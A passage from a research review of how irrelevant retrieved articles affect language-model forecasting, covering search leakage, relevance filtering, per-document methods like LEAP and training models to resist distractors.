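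Search can also turn up other people's forecasts. When the models in *LLM-SoccerArena* had web access, the share of their explanations that mentioned betting markets or odds rose by 60 percentage points. Some of their gain may have come from copying the odds, which would be little evidence of how well they read the news.

### Why the net score hides irrelevant evidence

On past questions, the change that these benchmarks measure has three parts:

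gain from search = value of useful articles + value of leaked outcomes − harm from irrelevant articles

Even without leaks, a gain of 0.031 from search could mean that useful articles improved the score by 0.031 and irrelevant ones did no harm, or that useful articles improved it by 0.051 and irrelevant ones worsened it by 0.020. Turning search off removes both kinds of article, so comparing scores with and without search can't distinguish these cases.

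Comparing two search services has the same problem. One service might lead to better forecasts because it found a fact that the other missed, or because it returned fewer useless pages. To isolate the effect of irrelevant articles, researchers have to keep the useful articles fixed and change only the irrelevant ones. Lu and Zhang's placebo experiment came close to doing this.

Chi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much unnecessary material forecasters use. After each question resolved, an agent assembled the evidence that had turned out to matter. About 63% of the sources that forecasters with search had cited were in that set. Some of the other 37% may still have been relevant, since the agent may have missed useful sources, and a source can be good evidence for an outcome that didn't happen. When the models also built causal graphs, their correct forecasts cited a higher share of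 sources from the set than their wrong ones did. That doesn't show that the other sources caused the errors, because good sources may be harder to find for difficult questions.

### Subjects where news helped or hurt

Karkar and Chopra broke their results down by subject, with 25 questions on each subject. The table gives the average accuracy of their four models, and the last column shows how much the change varied between models.

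| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news | Change in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 | +4 to +28 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 | −4 to +16 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 | −4 to +8 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 | −12 to 0 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 | −16 to 0 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 | −28 to +4 |

One question changes a single model's score by four points, so the smaller changes mean little. The larger ones are more convincing because they mostly go in the same direction across models. All four models improved on finance, and three got worse on both technology and entertainment. GPT-5 didn't get worse in any subject, while GPT-4.1 got worse in five.

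Karkar and Chopra attribute the losses to noise in the added text and to a tendency to give recent news too much weight. They didn't count how often each type of error occurred, so the three errors they name illustrate what can go wrong but don't explain the totals.

**Definition drift** is when retrieved text changes what the model takes the question to be about. In the MATS case, articles about a trucking show led the model to misread a question about a training programme. This is the only one of the three that clearly involves irrelevant evidence, since the show's registration dates have no bearing on when the programme opens applications.

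**Rumour overweighting** means treating speculation as if it settled the matter. In a forecast about US tariffs on China, speculative headlines led the model to switch from No (0.85 confidence) to Yes (0.65 confidence). The headlines were weak evidence rather than irrelevant, because they would be more common if the government were considering a tariff increase. The model erred by giving too little weight to the time a government needs to implement one.

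**Recency bias** means giving the latest news too much weight compared with longer-term patterns. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. The model first answered No because the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and few trading days were left. It then read that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that strategists had raised their targets to 6,100, and switched to Yes with a confidence of 0.54. The index's current level is useful evidence, but the strategists' targets are weak. The error is small, since 0.54 is close to a coin toss.

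In both the tariff and share-index cases, the model switched from a correct No to a wrong Yes. Lu and Zhang likewise found that forecasts generally rose with retrieval. Removing irrelevant articles wouldn't have prevented either mistake, because the articles that misled the model had some bearing on the question.

### Sources that made recall worse

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. On a sample of 100 events, adding news sources improved the average Brier score, but only slightly when the models could already see market prices.

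A separate test of 100 past events gave a less favourable result. All the events had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models could in principle remember the outcomes, and accurate reports were available online. Finding sources improved the answers for some events but often worsened them for those the models had recalled worst. This decline is more notable because any low scores that were due to chance should have improved on a second attempt.

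The team suggests that the sources were accurate but contained several similar numbers and dates. For example, a question might ask for a president's approval rating on one day, and an article might give ratings for several other days. Those ratings would be on topic but mostly useless, much like the related-topic passages that Amiraz and colleagues wrote. The team didn't test this explanation, and the task was to recall an outcome rather than forecast one.

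Yang, Mahns and colleagues also describe two questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart. Sources improved the forecasts for one and worsened them for the other. The team blames unreliable price-prediction websites, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which date's forecasts got worse, so the case is weak evidence for that explanation.

The team also links the sources to the models' tendency to give less extreme probabilities than the market. That would resemble the dilution effect in people, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because it compares the models' forecasts with market prices rather than with the same models' forecasts without sources. It also includes only outcomes that resolved Yes.

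### Missing facts and misread facts

*ForecastGym* comes closest to separating evidence the search missed from evidence the model misread. It collected search results for 150 questions every two days, starting on 14 September 2026. The models never beat the market. At the last collection before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176, while the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244.

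The team then examined 111 cases, from 49 questions, in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. For each case, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with access to the outcome, looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the forecaster had seen it. Missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Most often, the fact was public but the search hadn't retrieved it, often because only a different search service returned it. In other cases, the information was in sources that the search services indexed poorly, such as sales trackers and data dashboards.

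In one example of misreading, the question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three gave this strong evidence too little weight and put the probability between 0.43 and 0.60, compared with the market's 0.06.

This diagnosis doesn't show that irrelevant articles are harmless, because it had no category for them. If a useless article had raised a forecast from 0.3 to 0.5 and the search had also missed a decisive fact, Gemini would have attributed the error to the missing fact. The other labelling task had the same gap, since it sorted each set of results by whether the evidence pointed towards the outcome, against it, or both ways. Gemini was also one of the models under test, and it judged the errors knowing the outcome, which can make a fact look more decisive than it did at the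 time.

One *ForecastGym* case clearly involves irrelevant documents. Asked whether the Eagles would beat the Titans, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of the upcoming match. The other three models read the same pages correctly, and Claude did not repeat the error at the next collection.

Gemini's Brier score ranged from 0.212 with the search service Parallel to 0.255 with Serper, which returns Google results. That difference of 0.043 is larger than the 0.027 between the best and worst of the four main models. Gemini's scores with the three services other than Serper were within 0.006 of each other.

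Serper also returned the smallest share of relevant results, at 42%, but relevance doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. Exa scored slightly better than Tavily even though only 51% of its results counted as relevant, compared with 66% of Tavily's. Across all the collections, relevance was at most weakly related to the Brier score. The team counted a result as relevant if its title and snippet contained at least a third of the question's main words. This measures shared vocabulary, so an article on the right topic could count as relevant even if it contained nothing about the answer.

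The size of the models' updates had almost no correlation with the number of new pages since the last collection (0.02) and a stronger one with how far the market had moved (0.26). Newer models may therefore react less to the arrival of documents than the small models that Lu and Zhang tested. The *ForecastGym* models had advantages, though, because the benchmark merged near-duplicate articles and let the models keep notes between forecasts.

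### When search reveals the outcome

Tests on past questions have another problem, known as temporal leakage. Researchers often rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after the forecast date, but some of those pages get through and reveal what happened.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions. They retrieved roughly 100 pages per question from Google and 90 from DuckDuckGo, and used a language model to check them for information from after the cutoff date.

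| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave a major clue from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since their listed date, and others showed the wrong date. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, Google's filter returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.

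*ForecastGym* measured the effect on scores by repeating its original searches, with date filters on, after 60 questions had settled. The new results practically stated the outcome for 43% of questions with Serper, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. Gemini's Brier score was 0.224 with the saved original results, but 0.137 with Tavily's new ones and 0.080 with Exa's.

Leaks of this kind make search look more useful than it is and can hide harm from irrelevant articles. Karkar and Chopra found and removed some leaked articles. Any they missed would probably have helped the models, so leakage is unlikely to explain the losses in technology and entertainment.

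Alur and colleagues estimate that only about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Their automated check missed 9 of the 25 leaks they found by hand in a sample, so some leaks probably went unnoticed. But when they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question with at least five flagged results, the Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Their live test, where leaks were impossible, also showed a large benefit from search.

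El Lahib and colleagues also tested retrieval with the leaks removed. On 93 questions, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no retrieval and 0.242 after reading an average of 73.5 leak-free pages per question. The median score got slightly worse, from 0.090 to 0.102. The model may have mostly ignored the pages because they contained little useful information, or the pages may have improved some forecasts and damaged others by about the same amount. The average scores are consistent with either explanation. The questions were also unusual, because the team had chosen ones for which the search had returned a page revealing the answer. Removing every page with later information may have removed some of the best sources, including pages that had been useful before someone updated them.

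## Trials of filtering and of judging each document separately

To limit the harm from irrelevant articles, developers have mainly tried removing them before the model makes its forecast, or having the model judge each article separately and then combining the judgments with a fixed rule. Both methods have improved forecasts, but the trials mostly compared whole systems, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from handling irrelevant articles better.

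### Relevance thresholds

The simplest filter is a relevance cutoff. Halawi and colleagues kept articles rated at least 4 out of 6 for relevance, but didn't try other cutoffs or rating prompts. Their ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) removed retrieval as a whole but never the filter alone, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to the improvement they got from retrieval.

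The team checked the filter's ratings against GPT-4's ratings of the full text of 169 articles, which it treated as correct. The filter, which saw only the title and first 250 words, kept 73% of the articles that GPT-4 rated as relevant, but 35% of the articles it kept were irrelevant by GPT-4's rating. The average article was over three times as long as the part the filter saw, so a useful fact further down could not affect the filter's rating.

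Only Lu and Zhang directly compare a looser system with a stricter one. Qwen-calibrated, which had a higher cutoff and a lower limit on documents, had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.250 for Qwen-vanilla. But it also had a new prompt, which stressed that most such questions resolve No, and its average forecast was 0.10 lower. By the formula for a shifted forecast, lowering every forecast by 0.10 would have improved the score by about 0.058, most of the actual improvement of 0.066. Either the new prompt or the smaller number of documents could have lowered the forecasts that much without any change to the filter.

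Even the stricter system scored worse than Qwen-vanilla did without retrieval (0.159). The balanced placebo articles also shifted its forecasts more than any other system's, so a high cutoff gave little protection against text on the right topic.

Filtering ordinary news by publisher barely improved forecasts. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent of the archive's 10,600 publishers, the Brier score fell from 0.250 to 0.248. Well-known outlets also publish many articles that have no bearing on a question's answer.

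### Why relevant articles can be useless

A relevance rating measures how well a document fits the question rather than how much it should change the forecast. If the question is whether the retailer will file for bankruptcy, a column that repeats old rumours about its finances would probably score 5 or 6. A credit insurer's quarterly results might score 2, even if the insurer discloses in the eleventh paragraph that it has stopped covering the retailer's suppliers. A strict filter would keep the column and discard the insurer's results, which are the best evidence.

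Such ratings depend strongly on how well an article seems to fit the question. Lu and Zhang's fabricated articles, which a language model wrote with the question in view, received an average rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for real articles. Rerankers have a similar weakness, since they promote passages that look like answers.

In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that search systems built for language models should aim for usefulness instead of relevance. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small, old model, 500 factual questions with different mixes of gold passages and useless search results. It answered 51.4% correctly with three gold passages and two useless ones, but only 41.8% with three gold and seven useless ones. With useless passages alone it answered 8.0% correctly, compared with 23.6% when it had no passages.

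That last result favours using a relevance cutoff over a fixed number of documents. If a search finds nothing useful, a system that always passes on its five best articles will pass on five useless ones, but with a cutoff it can pass on none. The experiment covered only question answering, and newer models may handle irrelevant documents better.

### One rating or several?

If a single rating of a document is unreliable, collecting more ratings might help. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested this on question answering in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They varied only how a model scored the documents beforehand, keeping the questions, the retrieved documents, the answering model and the number of documents it read the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Mistral-7B when it read three documents. The CONFLICTS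 questions come with search results that may disagree, and the RAMDocs questions involve different people or things that share a name.

| Scoring method | Scoring calls for N documents | CONFLICTS | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.1 | 16.4 |
| One relevance rating each | N | 63.7 | 19.2 |
| Three relevance ratings each | 3N | 62.4 | 18.4 |
| One quality rating each | N | 64.6 | 17.8 |
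| Three quality ratings each | 3N | 64.1 | 18.4 |
| Relevance, consistency and conflict ratings | 2N + 1 | 65.8 | 18.6 |

No method that used more model calls was reliably better than a single relevance rating. Averaging three ratings instead of one changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points over repeated runs, partly because it mostly kept the same documents. Results from four other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, also gave no reason to prefer the methods that used more calls.

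Rating each article three times averages out random errors, but it can't correct a consistent preference for articles that merely fit the topic. To correct that, a forecaster would have to change the question it asks about each article. Rating is also easier in question answering, where a model can check whether a passage contains an answer.

The gain came mainly from choosing which documents to include when space was short. For Llama-3.1-70B on CONFLICTS, the gain was 11.4 points with room for three documents and 2.1 points with room for ten, which was enough for nearly every document. A forecaster with room for fifteen or more summaries might therefore gain less from the same ratings.

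### Forecasting once per document

Another approach is to have the model read every article, but one at a time. Lu and Zhang had Qwen-vanilla make one forecast for each document it had kept and one with no document, then took the median. This improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, which was still worse than its score without retrieval. They attribute the improvement to removing the model's tendency to give higher forecasts when it reads more documents.

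An invented example shows the effect of taking the median. Without any documents, the model's forecast about a retailer is 0.30, which is correct until there is relevant evidence. Four of the five articles about the retailer are irrelevant, but each shifts the forecast a little. The fifth is either also irrelevant or reports that the retailer's bank has demanded immediate repayment of its loans.

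| Document read | Forecast if the fifth is irrelevant | Forecast if the fifth is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Feature on the logo | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Interview with a shop designer | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| History of the first store | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Review of an advert | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Fifth document | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| **Median** | **0.345** | **0.345** |
| **Correct forecast** | **0.30** | **0.95** |

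In the first case the median works well. A model that read all five articles together and added up every small shift would reach 0.55. In the second case the median is the same, so the bank's demand has no effect. The model that added up every shift would reach 0.97, close to the correct 0.95.

Taking the median worsens the Brier score far more on a question with a lone decisive article than it improves the score on an ordinary question. With these numbers, the median gives the better average score only if fewer than about one question in seven has such an article. Important news usually appears in several outlets, which helps, but even if three of the five articles reported the bank's demand, the median would rise only to about 0.67.

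Forecasting from each article separately also misses evidence that emerges only from reading several together. One report might say that a retailer has a large loan due in October, and another that it has little cash. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the retailer may be unable to repay the loan.

### LEAP: one likelihood per document

A median treats every forecast as equally important. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, instead let strong evidence count for more. Their method works on documents that an agent has already collected:

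1. Set a prior, the probability before reading any evidence, from historical data if there is any and otherwise from the model's general knowledge.
2. Show the model one document at a time and ask which outcomes it supports or opposes, without asking for a forecast.
3. Convert those labels to likelihoods using a fixed table.
4. Group documents that rely on the same source and keep one from each group.
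5. Combine the prior and the likelihoods by a weighted form of Bayes' rule.

For a single yes-or-no outcome, the last step adds up logarithms:

log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + Σ wᵢ log(LRᵢ)

LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio of document i, and wᵢ is a weight for the kind of evidence it contains. In the table, an irrelevant document has a ratio of about 1, so its logarithm is zero and the document doesn't change the forecast. Strong support has a ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. With a prior of 0.30 and a weight of 1, any number of logo features would leave the forecast at 0.30, and the report about the bank would raise it to 0.71.

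The arithmetic handles irrelevant evidence correctly only if the model labels it correctly. If the model mislabeled one logo feature as strong support, the forecast would also rise to 0.71. The fixed table also limits how far decisive evidence can move the forecast, which the bank's demand should have raised to 0.95.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt containing all the same evidence. Their benchmark had 157 forecasting questions and 190 question-answering tasks that they had rewritten, mostly as multiple choice. LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models, lowering it from 0.274 to 0.210 for GPT-5.4-mini. It was slightly worse or about the same for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

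They then removed parts of the method in a test on 60 of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two such forecasts | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Averaging probabilities instead of using Bayes' rule | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
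| LEAP without repeated judgments | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior mattered most. Without it, LEAP did worse than the single prompt. But giving the single prompt the same prior closed less than a third of its gap with the full version of LEAP, so judging documents separately also seems to have helped. Grouping by source helped too, as expected if the model otherwise counts reprints of a story as new evidence.

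Repeated judgments brought a small gain here, unlike in the question-answering study. LEAP uses them differently, giving a document less weight when the model's judgments of it disagree. With only 60 tasks, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The experiment didn't vary the number of irrelevant documents, and LEAP used at most six documents per task. The results therefore show that LEAP can improve forecasts from a short list of evidence, but not how well it would work with twenty articles, most of them useless. Because the model sees each document alone, LEAP can also miss evidence that depends on a combination of articles, as the median can.

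### Updating a written belief

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), a model searches for evidence in up to ten steps. At each step, it writes down a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, then chooses its next search. Murphy calls the update "Bayesian-inspired" because the model writes each new probability itself, without applying a formula.

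In one run, the agent forecast whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its forecast fell from 0.50 to 0.05, then rose to 0.65 when it read about President Trump's executive order on the name. The forecast stayed at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches, as it should have. The agent then learned that the site used static map images, but lowered its forecast to 0.28 only when it submitted its answer. The site didn't make the change in time. The average of five runs was 0.57, so most runs missed the significance of the static maps.

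To test the written belief, Murphy removed it and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Removing it made a clear difference for two of three models on 200 prediction-market questions. The Brier scores below are converted from the index Murphy reports, 100 × (1 − √Brier).

| Model | Without written belief | With written belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
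| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Every agent could see the current market price, which on its own scored 0.034. Without the written belief, all three models did worse than the price. Their reading seems to have moved their forecasts away from a better number, although the comparison can't show whether irrelevant articles were the cause. The written belief made the two Gemini models' forecasts much more consistent from run to run. Murphy couldn't rule out that it also led to better searches. The written belief made little difference on 200 questions about data series, such as share prices.

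In a smaller test, the agent kept its latest belief and search result but dropped everything it had read earlier. On the 92 questions with complete results, the overall index rose from 72.7 to 75.1, with a 95% interval of −0.2 to 4.4 for the change. Dropping old search results therefore did no detectable harm and may have helped, although the agent risked losing evidence whose importance became clear only later.

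Murphy also tried a more formal method, similar to LEAP. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if the event were not. Murphy turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and applied Bayes' rule. On the same evidence for 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone and 0.088 for the agent with written beliefs.

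The likelihood ratios were the weak point. When Murphy asked the model for a ratio directly, the values were exaggerated and often pointed the wrong way. Even the ratings worked best when Murphy scaled down their effect. In the best version, the evidence counted for 35% of its nominal weight. When the model rated raw search results with only the search query for context, the best weight was 5%. Murphy chose these weights on the same 80 questions, which should have favored the formal method, but it still performed worse.

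This result doesn't contradict the gains from LEAP. Chen and colleagues compared separate judgments with a single reading of all the evidence, whereas Murphy compared them with an agent that revised its forecast after every search. Murphy's model also rated all the text from each search at once, about 7,600 characters on average, so one useful article could be mixed in with several useless ones. Condensing that text to about 800 characters before rating it improved the scores slightly.

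### Removing news from numerical forecasts

Removing all the news, the most drastic filter, has sometimes worked for forecasters that predict a series of numbers, such as the next twelve daily prices of a commodity. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on forecasting search trends, exchange rates and commodity prices. Some versions received up to 1,000 words of guidance that another model wrote based on earlier forecasts and their errors. The paper measures scaled average error, where lower is better and a simple seasonal forecast scores around 1.

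| Forecaster | With news | Without news |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.043 | 1.162 |
| Guidance based mainly on numbers | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Guidance on using news | 0.824 | 0.780 |

News helped the model when it had no guidance but slightly hurt it with either of the two sets of guidance. The first set still failed to prevent this harm, though it warned against inferring trends from the tone of the news and said that reports from weeks ago were already reflected in the price. It made an exception for events dated within the forecast period.

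News was still useful for writing the guidance. The forecaster scored 0.741 (lower is better) when the drafting model could see the articles from past cases, and 0.768 when it couldn't. The articles helped the drafting model estimate how large an effect a major event would have.

These results may not apply to questions about single events. A commodity's price history already reflects much of the public news about it, so removing the articles discards little information. A question such as whether a politician will resign has no such history, so a forecaster without news might miss the one report that settles it.

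Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Long News to Accurate Forecast*, shortened news articles instead of removing them. They trained a model to estimate how much each article helps a forecast, based on how much the forecast error grows when the article is heavily compressed. Articles with higher estimates kept more of their text. The table shows the root mean squared error, which can be compared only within a column because each series uses different units.

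| News given to the forecaster | Electricity | Bitcoin | Traffic | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1171 | 1108 | 36.9 | 28.7 |
| Compressed without the estimates | 697 | 2008 | 40.4 | 7.4 |
| Compressed using the estimates | 382 | 887 | 34.7 | 5.9 |

Ordinary compression made the Bitcoin forecasts much worse than having no news, while compression guided by usefulness gave the lowest error on all four series. Of the filters tried so far, the usefulness-guided one comes closest to measuring what a forecaster needs, because it learns from how articles affected past errors rather than from their topics. Because it relies on past errors, its main risk is that an article about a kind of event that was rare or absent in the training data may get a low usefulness estimate, and the compression could then remove the details that make the article important.

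## Trials of training and prompting models to ignore distractors

Developers can tell a model to ignore irrelevant text, or train it on inputs that contain some, instead of cleaning up the input. Most trials have tested these methods on question answering, where training often helped and instructions alone helped much less. Training has also improved forecasts, but no trial has shown that it makes forecasting models react less to irrelevant articles.

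### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues, who devised the score for how distracting a passage is, also used it to choose training data. They took 800 factual questions and gave each one five passages, in three versions:

- **Search results:** the top five passages from a Wikipedia search.
- **Reranked results:** the top five after a reranker had reordered them.
- **Hard distractors:** for half the questions, one passage with the answer and the four most distracting passages the team could find or generate. For the other half, five highly distracting passages and no answer.

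They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each version. The table shows the percentage of new questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Both the new questions and the training questions come from the Natural Questions dataset.

| Training | Answer in the passages | Answer not in the passages | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 12.8 | 40.3 |
| Search results | 62.4 | 21.0 | 46.9 |
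| Reranked results | 63.2 | 19.9 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 59.8 | 32.0 | 49.4 |

Compared with training on reranked results, training with hard distractors raised accuracy by 12 points when the answer was missing from the passages and lowered it by about 3 points when the answer was present. It also gave the best overall accuracy on two of three other datasets and came second on the third, PopQA, with 50.4% against 51.2%. On questions with no answer in the passages, the smaller model Llama-3.2-3B got worse after training on ordinary search results but improved from 15.2% to 21.4% with hard distractors.

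When no passage contains the answer, a model can answer correctly only from memory or by a lucky guess. Training on hard distractors therefore seems to have taught the models to ignore the passages more often. The hard version also guaranteed that half the examples had no passage containing the answer, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering from memory rather than from the difficulty of the distractors.

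*LongTraceRL* (2026) separates these two explanations better, because it compares training sets that have the same questions and gold passages and differ only in their distractors. Of the four types of distractor tested, training with random documents gave the lowest score. These documents almost never mentioned the people or things that the question was about, so the model could dismiss them easily and learned little from them.

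This lesson could make forecasts worse. No article published before an event contains the answer, so a model that has learned to rely on memory whenever the answer is missing might also ignore useful news.

### Near copies with a different date or place

In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) made distractors by rewriting the gold passage. A language model changed names, places or dates and reworded the question to be more open-ended, so that both passages seemed to answer it. The team used another prompt to rate each distractor from 1 to 5 for how relevant and confusing it was, and kept those that scored at least 4.

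Forecasters face this kind of text too, such as the pages about a 2018 football match that misled Claude Sonnet 5 in *ForecastGym*.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 2,589 such examples and 7,753 others that taught the model to write a plan before reasoning. Factuality, the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of false or misleading ones, rose from 78.4 to 83.8 on average across twelve benchmarks. But it fell from 83 to 71 on FinQA, which asks about numbers in financial reports, though that benchmark had only 100 questions.

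The team trained a version without distractors to measure their effect, and tested it on the 643 questions of the CRAG benchmark. The full method scored 39.2 and the untrained model 34.2. The paper reports 37.0 for the version without distractors, but the accuracy and error rates it lists for that version give 36.1. The distractors therefore added only 2 or 3 points, a gain small enough that some of it may be due to chance.

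### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

In the NoisyBench study, Lee and colleagues compared several remedies on the same models. The simplest was a prompt designed to help models find and use information in a large body of text. To train models, they built a dataset of questions with known answers. Some questions came with a distractor, some with a helpful hint, some with both and some with neither.

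They used this dataset for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They also used it for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows harmonic means over the eleven NoisyBench datasets with hard distractors.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
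|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| The same, also rewarding useful text | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Prompting barely helped either Qwen model, and supervised fine-tuning made both much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. The DeepSeek model improved with every method, but one near-zero score had lowered its starting mean.

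The last row adds what the team calls a rationale-aware reward. While reasoning, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked passage. A second model compares that passage with the text known to be useful and gives a reward if they match. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't show whether the model found the right text, because the model can answer correctly from memory or by guessing, even if the distractor confused it.

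It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from resistance to distractors. Qwen3-4B gained only 3 to 4 points on each of the three search-based datasets, but 16 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that had only become better at science would also score higher on those questions. Lee and colleagues report that the reward improved performance on clean problems too, which suggests some of the gain was general. On the search-based datasets, the DeepSeek model did better without the added reward than with it.

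The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence. Distractors misled the reasoning less often as training with the added reward went on. This measure would also suit forecasting, but the reward would be hard to transfer because using it requires knowing in advance which text is useful. For a forecasting question, that often becomes clear only after the event.

### Training a model to state its confidence

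The methods so far reward correct answers. Liu and colleagues, who had found that useless passages beside the right one made small models more confident, tried to correct the confidence itself. Their method, NOVA, uses three rules:

1. **Conflict independence:** if passages contradict each other, answer from memory, with the confidence the model would have without any passages.
2. **Noise invariance:** if some passages are irrelevant, give the same answer and confidence as if they weren't there.
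3. **Parametric fallback:** if no passage helps, answer from memory.

The second rule is close to the Bayesian condition for irrelevant evidence, applied to the model's confidence in its answer.

To make training examples, the team gave each model questions with three passages and collected 16 responses to each question. The model had to judge whether each passage could answer the question, apply the rules, and give an answer with a confidence level. The team discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't mention the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining response whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. After balancing the types of passage, the team had 1,945 examples from an initial 96,000 responses per model.

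The table compares a plain prompt, a prompt that contains the rules, and the trained model. The scores are averages over four datasets.

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, rules in prompt | ECE, trained | AUROC, plain | AUROC, rules in prompt | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
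| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

Putting the rules in the prompt lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all four models, but for three of them confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training improved both measures. The written reasoning seems to matter, because training on the answers and confidences alone raised ECE for both DeepSeek models. With ordinary Wikipedia search results in place of the planted passages, NOVA lowered the average ECE across the four models from 0.49 to 0.30. Accuracy rose slightly for three models and fell by about 5% for Llama.

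Even after training, an ECE of around 0.3 is poor. The improvement also came least from the case that matters most here. The team sorted the test questions by how many passages were highly relevant, and replaced the untrained model's responses with the trained model's in one group at a time. For Llama, ECE fell from 0.411 to:

- 0.336 when they replaced responses to questions with two or more such passages, where the conflict rule applies
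- 0.347 for questions with none, where the fallback rule applies
- 0.377 for questions with exactly one, where the rule about ignoring irrelevant passages applies

That last group also gave the smallest improvement for Qwen2.5-7B. It may have contained fewer questions or had less room for improvement. A direct test of the rule would compare the trained model's confidence on the same question with and without the irrelevant passages.

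A forecaster couldn't adopt the other two rules unchanged. News about an unsettled event often supports both outcomes, and a forecaster should weigh conflicting reports rather than discard them all. The fallback rule would work only if "helpful" meant diagnostic. If it meant that a passage states the answer, as it does in question answering, the forecaster would never use the news.

### Training forecasters on outcomes

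Every forecasting question eventually resolves, so the outcomes can be used to train a model. Ye and colleagues used them to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, as a search agent they call ALPHABET. The training data came from 1,028 Polymarket events, most with several forecast dates. For each date, the model searched and forecast 16 times, and training reinforced the attempts that got a better Brier score than the average of the 16. The only other training signals were small penalties for badly formatted answers and invalid tool calls, so the model got no direct reward for ignoring a useless article.

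On 230 later events, the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading probability evenly across the possible outcomes would score 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one date, which gave a score of 0.668.

To find out whether the agent had learned to find better articles or to use them better, the team saved the articles it collected before and after training. They gave each set to four models that couldn't search, and also asked each model to forecast without any articles. All the forecasters in the table used the same prompt.

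| Model reading the articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

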